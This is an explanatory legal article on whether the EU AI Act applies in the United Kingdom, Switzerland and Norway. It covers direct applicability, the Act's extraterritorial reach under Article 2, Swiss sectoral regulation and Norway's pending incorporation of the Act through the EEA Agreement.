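# Does the EU AI Act bind the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway?

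## What the claim says and how an EU regulation comes to bind a country

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 for the Union's 27 member states, and the EU amended it in July 2026, a few days before its heaviest duties were due to start. The United Kingdom left the Union in January 2020, and Norway and Switzerland never joined. Yet journalists, consultants and even law firms quite often write as if the Act were law in all three countries.

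The claim takes several forms, all wrong as stated but close to something true. The loosest is that the Act covers "Europe". A more careful-sounding version is that the Act covers Norway because it covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The British version is that the Act binds Britain because British firms must comply with it.

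### The Act's duties, fines and dates

The Act is essentially a product safety law, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. It treats AI systems as products that someone has to make safe, with stricter duties for riskier products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which either have a sensitive use, such as hiring, exam scoring or credit scoring, or serve as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's users must know that they are talking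 to a machine, and synthetic images, audio, video and text must be marked. Most AI falls into the lowest level, which adds few or no duties. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules on documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, testing and incident reporting.

Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional activity. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document it and design it for human oversight. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Authorities in each member state do most of the enforcement, while the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models.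 The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of the transparency duties.

The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states in its recitals that this was because technical standards and the national authorities were late. Guides from before that summer therefore often give outdated dates.

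| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August |
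| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

### The claim in print

The best-known example is ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets a user hold a spoken conversation with the chatbot. OpenAI released it in late September 2024 but held it back in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Windows Central, in *ChatGPT's human-like Advanced Voice Mode feature* (2024), attributed its absence from all of them to the AI Act, "presumably" because of the ban on emotion recognition.

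This explanation fails even for the EU. The ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), and it applied nowhere until February 2025. Taylor Wessing did cite reports that OpenAI had blamed the Act. But when TechRadar asked, OpenAI denied it and said that some parts of the world require extra external reviews before a launch (*OpenAI's Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU*, 2024). British subscribers had the feature by 3 October, though the AI Act's legal force in Britain had not changed in the week before the launch. Plus subscribers in the EU, Switzerland and the three EEA countries got it on 22 October, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024).

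Windows Central also credited the Act with protecting people in the EU, the EEA and Switzerland from LinkedIn's use of their data to train AI models. None of the Act's duties had started to apply in September 2024, so it could not have protected anyone.

The claim about Norway appears in compliance advice. An undated guide for small Norwegian businesses from the consultancy First AI Movers, written with August 2026 in mind, states that "Norway's EEA membership means the Act applies", even to a Norwegian company whose customers are all Norwegian. This is inconsistent with the guide's own advice to watch for a delay in incorporation, the formal step that adds an EU law to the EEA Agreement. Until incorporation happens and Norway gives the Act effect in its own law, the Act does not cover a sale between two Norwegian companies if neither the system nor its output is used in the EU. An undated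 page on Norway from the international law firm Morrison Foerster makes the same mistake by listing the AI Act under laws and regulations.

A document catalogue kept by CEDIA, an Ecuadorian research and education network, wrongly classes the Act as a multilateral agreement and lists 14 "countries involved", including the United Kingdom. The other 13 are EU members, but the list omits another 14 members that the Act binds. The mistake in the category may explain the mistake in the list, since states join an agreement by signing it but do not sign EU regulations.

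Sentences like "UK firms must act now to comply", from the accountancy firm PwC, are much more common. PwC states on the same page that the firm's system or its output must be meant for the EU, so the advice as a whole is sound. But a reader who remembers only the quoted sentence is left with the British version of the claim, that the Act binds the UK.

### Direct applicability, and where it stops

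The word "Act" misleads British readers in particular, because to them an Act is a statute passed by a parliament. *Navigating the EU AI Act*, a paper on digital medical products, points out that despite its name the law is an EU regulation, like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.

Article 288 of the *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2012) makes a regulation "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Directly applicable means that it becomes law in each member state on the dates it sets, without a national statute, and that national courts apply the EU text itself. A directive, the EU's other main kind of law, generally requires each member state to pass its own legislation to carry it out. Under a regulation like the AI Act, member states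 must still name the authorities that will enforce it and lay down rules on penalties.

The same sentence of the treaty gives a regulation force only in the member states, and the AI Omnibus ends with the same wording. Even within the Union, a regulation may not apply in every member state, because some have opt-outs from certain regulations, as EUR-Lex's official summary *European Union regulations* notes.

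That gives a simple membership test, and the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway all fail it. The AI Act is not law in any of them by its own force. If it has effects there, something besides Article 288 must produce them, and there are three candidates:

- **Extraterritorial reach.** Article 2 of the Act places duties on companies outside the EU because of what they sell or cause to be used inside it.
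- **The EEA Agreement.** The EEA Joint Committee, a body of the EU and the three EEA EFTA states (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), can add an EU law to the agreement, after which Norway must give it effect at home.
- **The Windsor Framework.** This part of the UK's withdrawal treaty keeps certain EU laws, mainly on goods, in force in Northern Ireland.

When an EU regulation applies to people or companies outside the EU, it does not change the law of the country they are in. The EEA Agreement and the Windsor Framework can change a country's own law, but Switzerland is not party to either.

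### What "binds" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the verb "bind". For example, a recruitment agency in Bergen might use software to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act.

When people say that a law binds a country, they normally mean that it governs conduct that never crosses the border. If the Act were part of Norwegian law, Norwegian authorities could pursue the agency over how it ranks Norwegian applicants for a job in Bergen, once the high-risk rules apply. A French agency will be in that position in France from 2 December 2027.

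Now suppose the Act is not part of Norwegian law, but the agency also ranks candidates for an employer in Copenhagen, who uses the ranking there. The agency will have duties under the Act for that work, because the output is used in the EU, but not for its Bergen vacancies. The Act then binds the company for part of its business without binding Norway.

In a looser sense, the Act also binds a company that follows it by choice or because a customer insists. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reports that EU clients have begun to ask for evidence of readiness when they choose suppliers. The Commission encourages voluntary compliance through its AI Pact, which invites providers and deployers "from Europe and beyond" to meet the Act's key obligations. A supplier that promises compliance in a contract owes it to the customer, but no regulator can fine the supplier under the Act for work that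 the Act does not cover.

The British version of the claim is that the Act is law in the UK because some companies must comply with it. Careful writers avoid this mistake by stating which companies must comply. The Confederation of British Industry writes in *The EU AI Act* that British businesses must comply if they develop or deploy a system that is used in the EU. The London law firm Edwin Coe writes in *Introducing the EU AI Act* that EU regulations do not automatically apply within the UK, but a UK company that sells into the EU must comply with this one.

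### Why people believe it

The GDPR is probably the main reason people think the AI Act binds these countries. It is also an EU regulation about digital technology, and it applies in Norway and, in a domestic version, in Britain. Anyone who learned compliance work on the GDPR would expect the next big EU regulation to apply in the same way.

The GDPR became law in Norway and Britain through steps that the AI Act has not been through. Norway made the GDPR part of its law with the Personal Data Act of 2018, according to the Norwegian chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), which adds that the AI Act will apply there only after its own legislative process through the EEA Agreement. Britain was still a member state when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and it kept the text as domestic law when it left. The AI Act came into force more than four years after Britain left,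 so it was not among the laws Britain kept. Switzerland never adopted the GDPR and has its own data protection statute.

The analogy holds on one point. The compliance company ISMS.online says in *Does the EU AI Act Apply to UK Businesses?* that the Act's reach over foreign companies mirrors the GDPR's, which is broadly right. But this concerns companies that do business in the EU, not the countries they are based in.

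The claim is easier to believe because officials and lawyers say "Europe" when they mean the EU. The Commission's page, for example, describes the aim of the rules as trustworthy AI "in Europe". Technology companies also tend to treat the EU, the EEA, Switzerland and often the UK as one region when they plan a release, as OpenAI did with its voice feature. A customer in Zurich or Oslo who finds a product missing can easily assume that one law is the reason in all these places.

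### The opposite error

Some people make the opposite mistake and conclude that, because the Act is not law in their country, they can ignore it until their own parliament legislates. In *Does the EU AI Act apply to your UK business?* (2026), the English law firm Higgs describes the instinctive British reaction as "Post-Brexit, that's an EU issue". In Norway, Mery Zadeh, an executive at the AI governance company Lumenova AI, complained on 1 September 2026 of a widespread belief that firms have plenty of time because the Norwegian law will not come until 2027. Her opinion piece in Digi.no, *Norske bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026), cites no survey to show how widespread the belief is, and her employer has an interest in the matter. Much of her case also concerns leaked data and faulty answers, which are problems regardless of the law.

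The belief starts from the fact that Norway had no AI law in place when the transparency duties began in the EU on 2 August 2026. The news agency NTB reported this in Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). In *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, Odd Inge Teige (2026) wrote on 4 November that the country was still preparing its legislation and that a consultation opened five days earlier did not change any existing Norwegian rule.

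Some Norwegian firms may not be able to wait for the Norwegian law. In *The EU AI Act*, the Norwegian law firm BAHR advises asset managers that the transparency duties already affect them if their AI systems produce output used in the EU. Its examples are an investment decision for an EU fund, communication with EU investors and the assessment of an EU company that a fund might buy. BAHR does not expect the work to be onerous for most of these managers, because their AI systems are not high-risk and they can largely adapt existing procedures. An asset manager whose funds, investors and targets are all Norwegian has none of these links to the EU, and can reasonably read the Act as allowing it to wait for the Norwegian law.

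## Companies outside the EU, and why Switzerland is the plainest case

A Norwegian asset manager with EU investors or a Zurich software firm with a customer in Munich has duties under the AI Act only if it has one of the links to the EU listed in Article 2(1), regardless of its own country's law. Switzerland is the plainest case because the Act can apply to anyone there only through such links.

### The links that count

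The first paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* names seven groups, and the July 2026 amendment left it unchanged. Point (a) matters most to foreign firms. It covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or puts a system into service there, wherever the provider is based. Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the Union for the first time, for payment or free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own system, in the Union. The rule is meant to let EU and foreign providers compete on equal terms, according to recital 21, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, in the text reprinted with Smuha's introduction.

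Point (b) covers deployers based or located in the EU. Point (c) covers providers and deployers in a third country, meaning one where the Act is not law, if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". This output rule mentions only AI systems, so a foreign developer of a general-purpose model comes under the Act by placing the model on the EU market, not merely because someone in Paris reads text it produced.

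Under point (d), importers and distributors have to check a foreign provider's high-risk system before they pass it on, so a Swiss supplier will get questions about compliance from its customers before an authority asks any. Point (e) covers manufacturers that sell a product containing an AI system in the EU under their own name, such as a Swiss maker of lifts with an AI safety component. The last two points cover the EU representatives of foreign providers and "affected persons" located in the Union.

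The Act exempts some foreign activity even when it has a link to the EU. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts foreign public authorities that use AI in law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state, if their country offers adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Swiss police who share an AI system's results with German colleagues under a cooperation agreement could rely on this exemption.

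### Must the use in the EU be intended?

Recital 22 illustrates the output rule with an outsourcing example. A company in the EU hires an operator outside it for a task that involves a high-risk AI system. The operator runs the system abroad on data lawfully transferred from the EU and sends back only the result. Nobody has placed the system on the EU market or used it there, so without point (c) the company could avoid the Act by sending the work outside the EU.

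Article 2 applies where the output "is used" in the Union, but recital 22 refers to output that is "intended to be used" there. Suppose a Zurich developer sells software to a Swiss retailer, and the retailer forwards some of the results to its branch in Milan without telling the developer. Article 2's wording covers the developer, but the recital's probably does not, although it leaves open whose intention counts.

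Both readings have decent arguments behind them. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from the wording of an article, and a test of intention would be easy to evade with a line in a contract. But the court does use recitals to interpret articles, and a developer can hardly prepare documents and human oversight for a use it knows nothing about. Published summaries differ too. The American law firm Faegre Drinker refers to outputs "intended for use in the EU", and PwC's advice to British firms also assumes intention, while BAHR and the Confederation of British Industry refer only to use. A firm that knows its results go to the EU is covered on both readings, so the disagreement matters only for results that get there without the firm's knowledge.

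The Commission has not settled the point in its guidance on high-risk systems. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines published in May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow. Even a clear statement in the guidelines would not be final, because the European Commission (2026) notes in the draft that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

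### What a foreign firm has to do, and what happens if it refuses

Under Article 22, a provider outside the EU must appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU before making a high-risk system available on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and completed the required assessment, keeps the documents for ten years, and answers the authorities, who may write to it instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authority why.

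Since August 2025, Article 54 has also required foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an EU representative. It exempts open-source models unless they pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk from the most powerful models. The Swiss National AI Institute released one such open-source model, Apertus, in 2025. The Swiss chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes it as the country's first open-source multilingual language model. Its makers need no EU representative unless it poses a systemic risk.

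High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. For an AI safety component in a product such as a lift, the assessment is part of the product's existing safety procedure, which often involves an independent body.

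The German government's February 2026 bill named the Federal Network Agency as the main enforcer of these rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act implementing EU Regulation on Artificial Intelligence (Draft Act 97/26)*. Germany's law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), published the finished act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, on 28 July.

A German inspector has no powers in Zurich, but an authority can still enforce the Act from within the EU. It can demand documents from the provider or its representative and carry out some inspections remotely. If a system poses a risk and the provider does not correct it, the authority can ban the system from the national market or have it withdrawn. Other member states must then follow, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. An authority can also act simply because the provider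 has no representative. These orders work even if the provider ignores them, because importers, distributors and customers in the EU have to respect them.

Fines are harder to enforce, because an authority can fine a foreign firm but nothing in the Act obliges a Swiss authority to collect the money. A firm with no office or assets in the EU might not pay, and the real penalty would be losing its EU customers. Enforcement is weakest under the output rule, since there may be no product in the EU to withdraw. Nobody has tried any of this with hiring tools yet, because the high-risk rules for them have not started to apply.

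### One hiring tool, four cases

Suppose a company in Zurich develops a tool that ranks job applicants. Whether the Act applies depends on where the tool and its rankings go.

| What happens | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the tool only to a Swiss employer, who uses it for jobs in Switzerland | No | Neither the tool nor its rankings enter the EU |
| The company sells the tool to an employer in Munich | Yes | The company places a system on the EU market, and the employer is a deployer in the EU |
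| The company runs the tool in Zurich, and its Munich subsidiary hires people from the rankings | Yes | The output is used in the EU |
| An employer in Zurich uses the tool for a Zurich job, and one applicant lives in Germany | Contested, probably no | The applicant is in the EU, but the employer uses the ranking in Switzerland |

The Swiss sale brings no duties under the AI Act now or in December 2027, but Swiss law still applies. According to Chambers, the Gender Equality Act prohibits discriminatory hiring, including by biased AI systems, and the Data Protection Act gives people a right to information about automated individual decisions.

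When the company sells the tool to the Munich employer, a few rules already apply. The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace probably rules out a feature that reads applicants' moods from a video interview. If the tool includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, since August 2026 the company has had to make sure they know it is a machine. The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. The company will then need a conformity assessment and an EU representative, and the employer will have to inform applicants about the tool's use. A tool on the EU market before that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly.

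The Munich subsidiary case closely resembles the outsourcing example in recital 22. The company intends the rankings for use in Germany, so the argument about intention does not arise. The prohibitions apply now, and from December 2027 the company will also have a deployer's duties, such as human oversight. Its duties as a provider are less clear, because several of them arise when a provider places a system on the EU market or puts it into service in the Union, and here the tool stays in Zurich. Read literally, Article 22 does not even require the company to appoint a representative. A court might well read these provisions more broadly, since the output rule is meant to prevent circumvention.

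The applicant who lives in Germany is the contested case. The output rule depends on where someone uses the output, not on where the person it describes lives. Recital 22 does include protecting people located in the Union among its aims, and Article 2 lists affected persons there among those to whom the Act applies. But that entry makes more sense as a source of rights for people affected by a system the Act already covers, such as the right to an explanation of certain decisions. If it extended the Act to new systems, any employer in the world that used such a tool to assess an applicant living in Germany would have to comply. The answer is less certain if the tool also writes the rejection letter and the applicant reads it at home in Konstanz, because the letter is output too. If the Act does apply, the dates are the same as for the Munich subsidiary.

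### Swiss law

Swiss voters declined to join the EEA in 1992, and Switzerland's relations with the EU rest on separate agreements, none of which brings in the AI Act. In its February 2025 overview of AI regulation, the Swiss Federal Administration states that the Act "is not binding for Switzerland" but affects Swiss exporters to the EU. Business media give a shorter version that is easier to misread. The finews.ch column *KI im Einsatz, Haftung ungeklärt* (28 September 2026) opens by stating that the duties in force in the EU since 2 August also affect companies based in Switzerland. That is correct for a Zurich insurer whose chatbot serves customers in Germany, but not for one whose customers are all Swiss.

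The overview gave the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, three options. According to the German original, BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the government could continue with rules for individual sectors, ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, or ratify the convention and also model Swiss law on the EU's Act. The last option might have made it easier to sell Swiss products with AI components in the EU, but it would also have meant dense regulation at home. In a separate legal analysis, the Swiss Federal Administration concluded that moving closer to the Act would require extensive legislation.

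On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to keep any changes to the law as sector-specific as possible. General rules will cover only matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The Zurich law firm Homburger concludes in *Swiss AI Regulation* that there will be no Swiss equivalent of the AI Act. Businesses had mostly been critical of adopting the Act in full, partly because they feared bureaucracy. However, most of the 41 federal offices that answered a 2024 survey thought a purely sectoral approach was insufficient.

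### The Council of Europe's convention

The convention is easy to confuse with the Act because both concern AI, both date from 2024, and the institutions behind them have similar names. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, including Switzerland, Norway and the United Kingdom, and is not part of the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a treaty that countries join by choice. Switzerland chaired the negotiations, in which 57 countries took part. When the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, the signatories included the EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States.

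The convention requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of AI systems, but gives them wide freedom over how to do so. It lists no banned practices, although states must consider whether bans are necessary. It applies directly to public authorities, while governments decide how to deal with private companies. The law firm Bär & Karrer notes in *No Swiss AI Act* (2025) that the convention is not self-executing, so it does not bind private parties until Switzerland changes its own law. A Swiss company therefore cannot breach the convention in the way it could breach the AI Act by selling an uncertified system in Munich.

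Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025 but has not yet passed the laws it needs to ratify it. Swiss law had no equivalent, for example, of the convention's general framework for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems. The government first promised to open a public consultation on a draft by the end of 2026, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* still gives that date. On 28 October 2026, however, the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) gave spring 2027 as the new date in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* reported the same. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Until it becomes law, Switzerland has no overarching AI legislation.

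More recent news has not changed this. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the Federal Council had rejected a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, while partly sharing the concern behind it. The motion concerned the AI summit Geneva will host in June 2027, not adoption of the EU's Act.

### Product tests and the cost of staying outside

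The closest thing to a treaty link is the Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA) between Switzerland and the EU, in force since 1 June 2002 according to the Swiss economics ministry's page *MRA Switzerland* (SECO). A manufacturer needs only one conformity assessment, in Switzerland or in the EU, to sell in both markets. The agreement covers 20 product sectors, which make up 76 percent of Switzerland's industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

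The agreement did not cover the AI Act's requirements when the Swiss Federal Administration examined it in February 2025. The Act affects products with AI components in 12 of the agreement's 20 sectors, including machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. A Swiss manufacturer of a high-risk product in these sectors would have to obtain a second assessment from a body in the EU, appoint a representative there for the AI aspects and put the importer's address on the packaging. These costs were expected from August 2027, but the AI Omnibus has since moved the start to August 2028.

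The figure of 12 sectors may overstate the burden because it includes motor vehicles and tractors, for which the Act leaves the detailed AI requirements to the sectors' own legislation. For some other products, the amended Article 2 allows the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so nobody can yet reliably estimate the cost of the gap.

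The EU has refused to update the agreement since May 2021 because of a dispute over institutional questions. Swiss makers of medical devices have therefore lost recognition and already need an EU assessment and an EU representative. The agreement makes little difference for a hiring tool, because such software is outside the product sectors it covers and the provider assesses the tool without a testing body.

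On 2 March 2026, Switzerland and the EU signed a package that includes a revised mutual recognition agreement (MRA), as the industry association MedTech Europe reported in *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). The upper house of the Swiss parliament finished debating the package on 1 October, according to the trade association sgv's *Weiterentwicklung der Abkommen mit der EU* (2026), but it is not yet in force. The revised MRA would oblige the two sides to keep adding new EU laws in the areas it covers, and Swiss law would have to achieve the same results as those laws. The Swiss Federal Council's factsheet does not mention the AI Act. If the two sides added the AI Act's product rules, Switzerland would have to match them for products such as lifts and toys, but still not for software that ranks job applicants.

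## Norway and the European Economic Area

Unlike Switzerland, Norway is party to the EEA Agreement. Under this treaty, in force since 1994, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt the EU laws that govern the single market. They adopt these laws one at a time, and as of 12 November 2026 they had not yet adopted the AI Act.

### From EU regulation to Norwegian law

An EU regulation normally becomes Norwegian law in five steps:

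1. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein assess whether the regulation concerns something the EEA Agreement covers, such as the free movement of goods and services.
2. They negotiate adaptation text with the EU, which adjusts the regulation for countries outside the EU's institutions.
3. The EEA Joint Committee adopts a decision that adds the regulation, with its adaptations, to the agreement. The EU and the three states, which speak with one voice, must both agree, so either side can hold it up.
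4. The Storting, Norway's parliament, consents to the decision if Norway has made a reservation under Article 103 of the agreement.
5. A Norwegian statute or government regulation gives the EU regulation effect in Norway.

Article 103 of the EEA Agreement lets Norway make a reservation when its constitution requires the Storting's consent to a decision of the EEA Joint Committee. The constitution requires that consent for an international commitment that calls for a new statute. If Norway makes the reservation, the decision does not take effect until Norway has reported that the Storting agrees. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, which is responsible for the AI Act in Norway, intends to make one because the Act requires changes to Norwegian statutes and will affect budgets and the organisation of public authorities. The ministry gives these reasons in a note reprinted in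 *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* on Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU legislation.

Norway has little freedom in the last step. Under Article 7(a) of the EEA Agreement, the three states must make an EU regulation part of their law "as such", whereas Article 7(b) lets them choose how to carry out a directive. The ministry's note cites point (b) for the AI Act, but this must be a slip, because the ministry then describes the rule in point (a), that Norway may not change the text beyond what the adaptations allow. Norway usually passes a short statute with a clause declaring that the regulation applies as Norwegian law. The ministry has proposed such a clause for the AI Act, according to the Norwegian Medical Association's summary of the draft (Legeforeningen, *Høring*, 2025).

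### The "EEA relevance" label

The AI Act's official title ends with the words "Text with EEA relevance". This label records only the EU institutions' view that the law concerns a subject the EEA Agreement covers. A reader could easily misread it as meaning that the Act applies throughout the EEA, which may be behind some of the mistaken compliance advice about Norway. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein make their own assessment, and they can incorporate a law that lacks the label or conclude that a law with the label is not relevant. The label does not remove any of the later steps of incorporation.

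The Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 did not have the label, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, included it in its version of 6 December 2022. By then, the Norwegian government had already sent the Commission a national position on the proposal. In the autumn of 2023, a government working group made its own assessment and concluded that the Act was relevant. The ministry's note, last updated in December 2024, classes the Act as relevant and "acceptable", with an exception for subjects outside the agreement. Norway has therefore completed the first step but faces difficulties in the second.

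### The Commission's powers over AI models

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and it can fine the provider. An implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out the procedure, which the ministry summarises in a note reprinted in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening a case.

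Unlike France, Norway has not accepted powers of this kind by joining the EU treaties. The ministry's 2024 note on Europalov states that the adaptation text therefore has to deal with them. The ministry sees the same difficulty with AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a company's chatbot that runs on its own model, because the Act moves supervision of these systems to EU level too.

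The EFTA Surveillance Authority, a body in Brussels that checks whether Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein comply with the EEA Agreement, often does for them what the European Commission does inside the EU. It already enforces the EEA's competition rules against companies, for example, and can fine them. Giving it the Commission's role under the AI Act would raise fewer constitutional problems than letting the Commission fine a company in Oslo, since Norway belongs to EFTA and not to the EU. But the authority would need people who can evaluate advanced AI models, or would have to rely heavily on the Commission's work.

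It is not clear which solution the negotiators will choose. In its November 2026 note, the ministry was still assessing what adaptations the July regulation needs. It also observed that few or no Norwegian companies provide general-purpose models. The problem would therefore affect hardly anyone in Norway at present, although it may be delaying the whole Act.

### Police, courts and borders

The EEA Agreement is mainly about trade, and the ministry lists police and judicial cooperation, border and passport control, and foreign and security policy as subjects outside it. The ministry therefore considers that the AI Act's provisions on law enforcement and criminal procedure fall outside the agreement in principle. The best known of these provisions restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. Some provisions could still apply to Norway through the Schengen cooperation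 on borders and policing, which Norway takes part in under a separate agreement. The ministry planned to examine this with the Ministry of Justice.

Even if Norway fully incorporated the Act through the EEA, the Act would therefore probably not protect people in Oslo and Stockholm equally against the police's use of AI. Shops in the two cities would, however, have the same duties.

On 1 October 2025, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, Datatilsynet, recommended that Norway adopt the whole Act through national law, including the parts that EEA rules do not cover, according to MLex's *Norway's DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025). It argued that Norwegians should not have weaker legal protection than people in the EU, according to Biometric Update's *Norway's data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification*. Nothing in the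 EEA Agreement prevents this. Norway would be copying the EU rules by choice, and the Storting could later change its version without asking the EU.

Datatilsynet also asked for a general ban, stricter than the Act, on using faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, whatever the purpose. The ministry had assumed that this is already illegal in Norway. Datatilsynet replied that the law should ban it explicitly because there could be borderline cases.

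The government has begun work on separate rules, at least for the police. A consultation in the winter of 2025–26 covered using AI to identify people after the event, for example in recorded video. KK-utvalget (2026), the committee that oversees the police's secret surveillance, welcomed the proposal's use of the AI Act's level of protection as a starting point. If these rules are passed, Norwegian police will have duties that resemble the Act's but come entirely from Norwegian law.

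### The draft law and its delays

Norway originally hoped to keep pace with the EU. In its 2023–24 session, the Storting considered a motion for the government to prepare for the Act to take effect in Norway at the same time as in the EU. By March 2025 this was no longer possible for the first prohibitions, which had started to apply in the EU the month before. Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, still spoke of being "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), from the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, gave her target for the Norwegian law as late summer 2026.

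The ministry sent out a draft law on 30 June 2025 and asked for comments by 30 September. The same consultation covered ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention. Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) supported both plans in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025).

Most of the draft deals with matters the Act leaves to each country. It makes the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) the coordinating supervisor, alongside authorities for individual sectors, and Norway's point of contact with the EU. The ministry proposed no criminal penalties, but asked whether public bodies should be liable to fines and whether the law should apply on the continental shelf, where Norway has its oil and gas platforms. It received just under 150 responses.

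In late summer 2026 there was still no law, or even a bill. Tung now planned a consultation in the autumn on the EU's changes to the Act, then a bill in spring 2027, according to a report by the news agency NTB that the newspaper Dagsavisen published on 2 August. She described the bill as an ambition and said progress depended partly on the talks with the EU about adaptations and incorporation. The Storting's information service had reported in June that the date of incorporation was still unclear.

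Tung left before carrying out the plan. By mid-September Torgeir Micaelsen had taken over, and the commentator Haraldsen (2026), in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, was urging him to start with a completely new national AI strategy. The consultation opened in the autumn as planned, on 30 October, and covered the AI Omnibus. Teige reported that Micaelsen presented the changes as simpler requirements for businesses and more opportunities to test new products. The AI Omnibus is a separate EU regulation that also needs incorporation, so it adds to the negotiators' work.

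According to the ministry's note of 12 November 2026, the most recent official statement, the AI Act is not yet part of the EEA Agreement and the government has not settled when the Norwegian law will give it effect. The note does not repeat the spring 2027 target. The omission may not be significant, since the note is about the Commission's procedures and mentions the Norwegian law only in passing, but the target still rests on a former minister's email to a news agency.

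### How the GDPR got there faster

The GDPR shows that the procedure can work quickly, even for a large and politically sensitive regulation. It began to apply in the EU on 25 May 2018. The EEA Joint Committee incorporated it on 6 July, and it took effect in Norway on 20 July, eight weeks later than in the EU.

Before the Joint Committee adopted its decision, the Norwegian government submitted a single bill to the Storting that contained both the new Personal Data Act and a request for consent to the decision. So Norway had its statute ready when the committee acted, and needed only two more weeks.

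However, the GDPR was easier to adapt because national authorities enforce it and impose the fines, so Norway did not have to accept a Commission power to fine Norwegian companies. The main institutional question was the role of the three countries' data protection authorities on the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's authorities settle disputes among themselves. The three countries' authorities take part without a vote. The AI Act's board of national representatives could use a similar arrangement, but that would not solve the problem of the Commission's powers over AI models.

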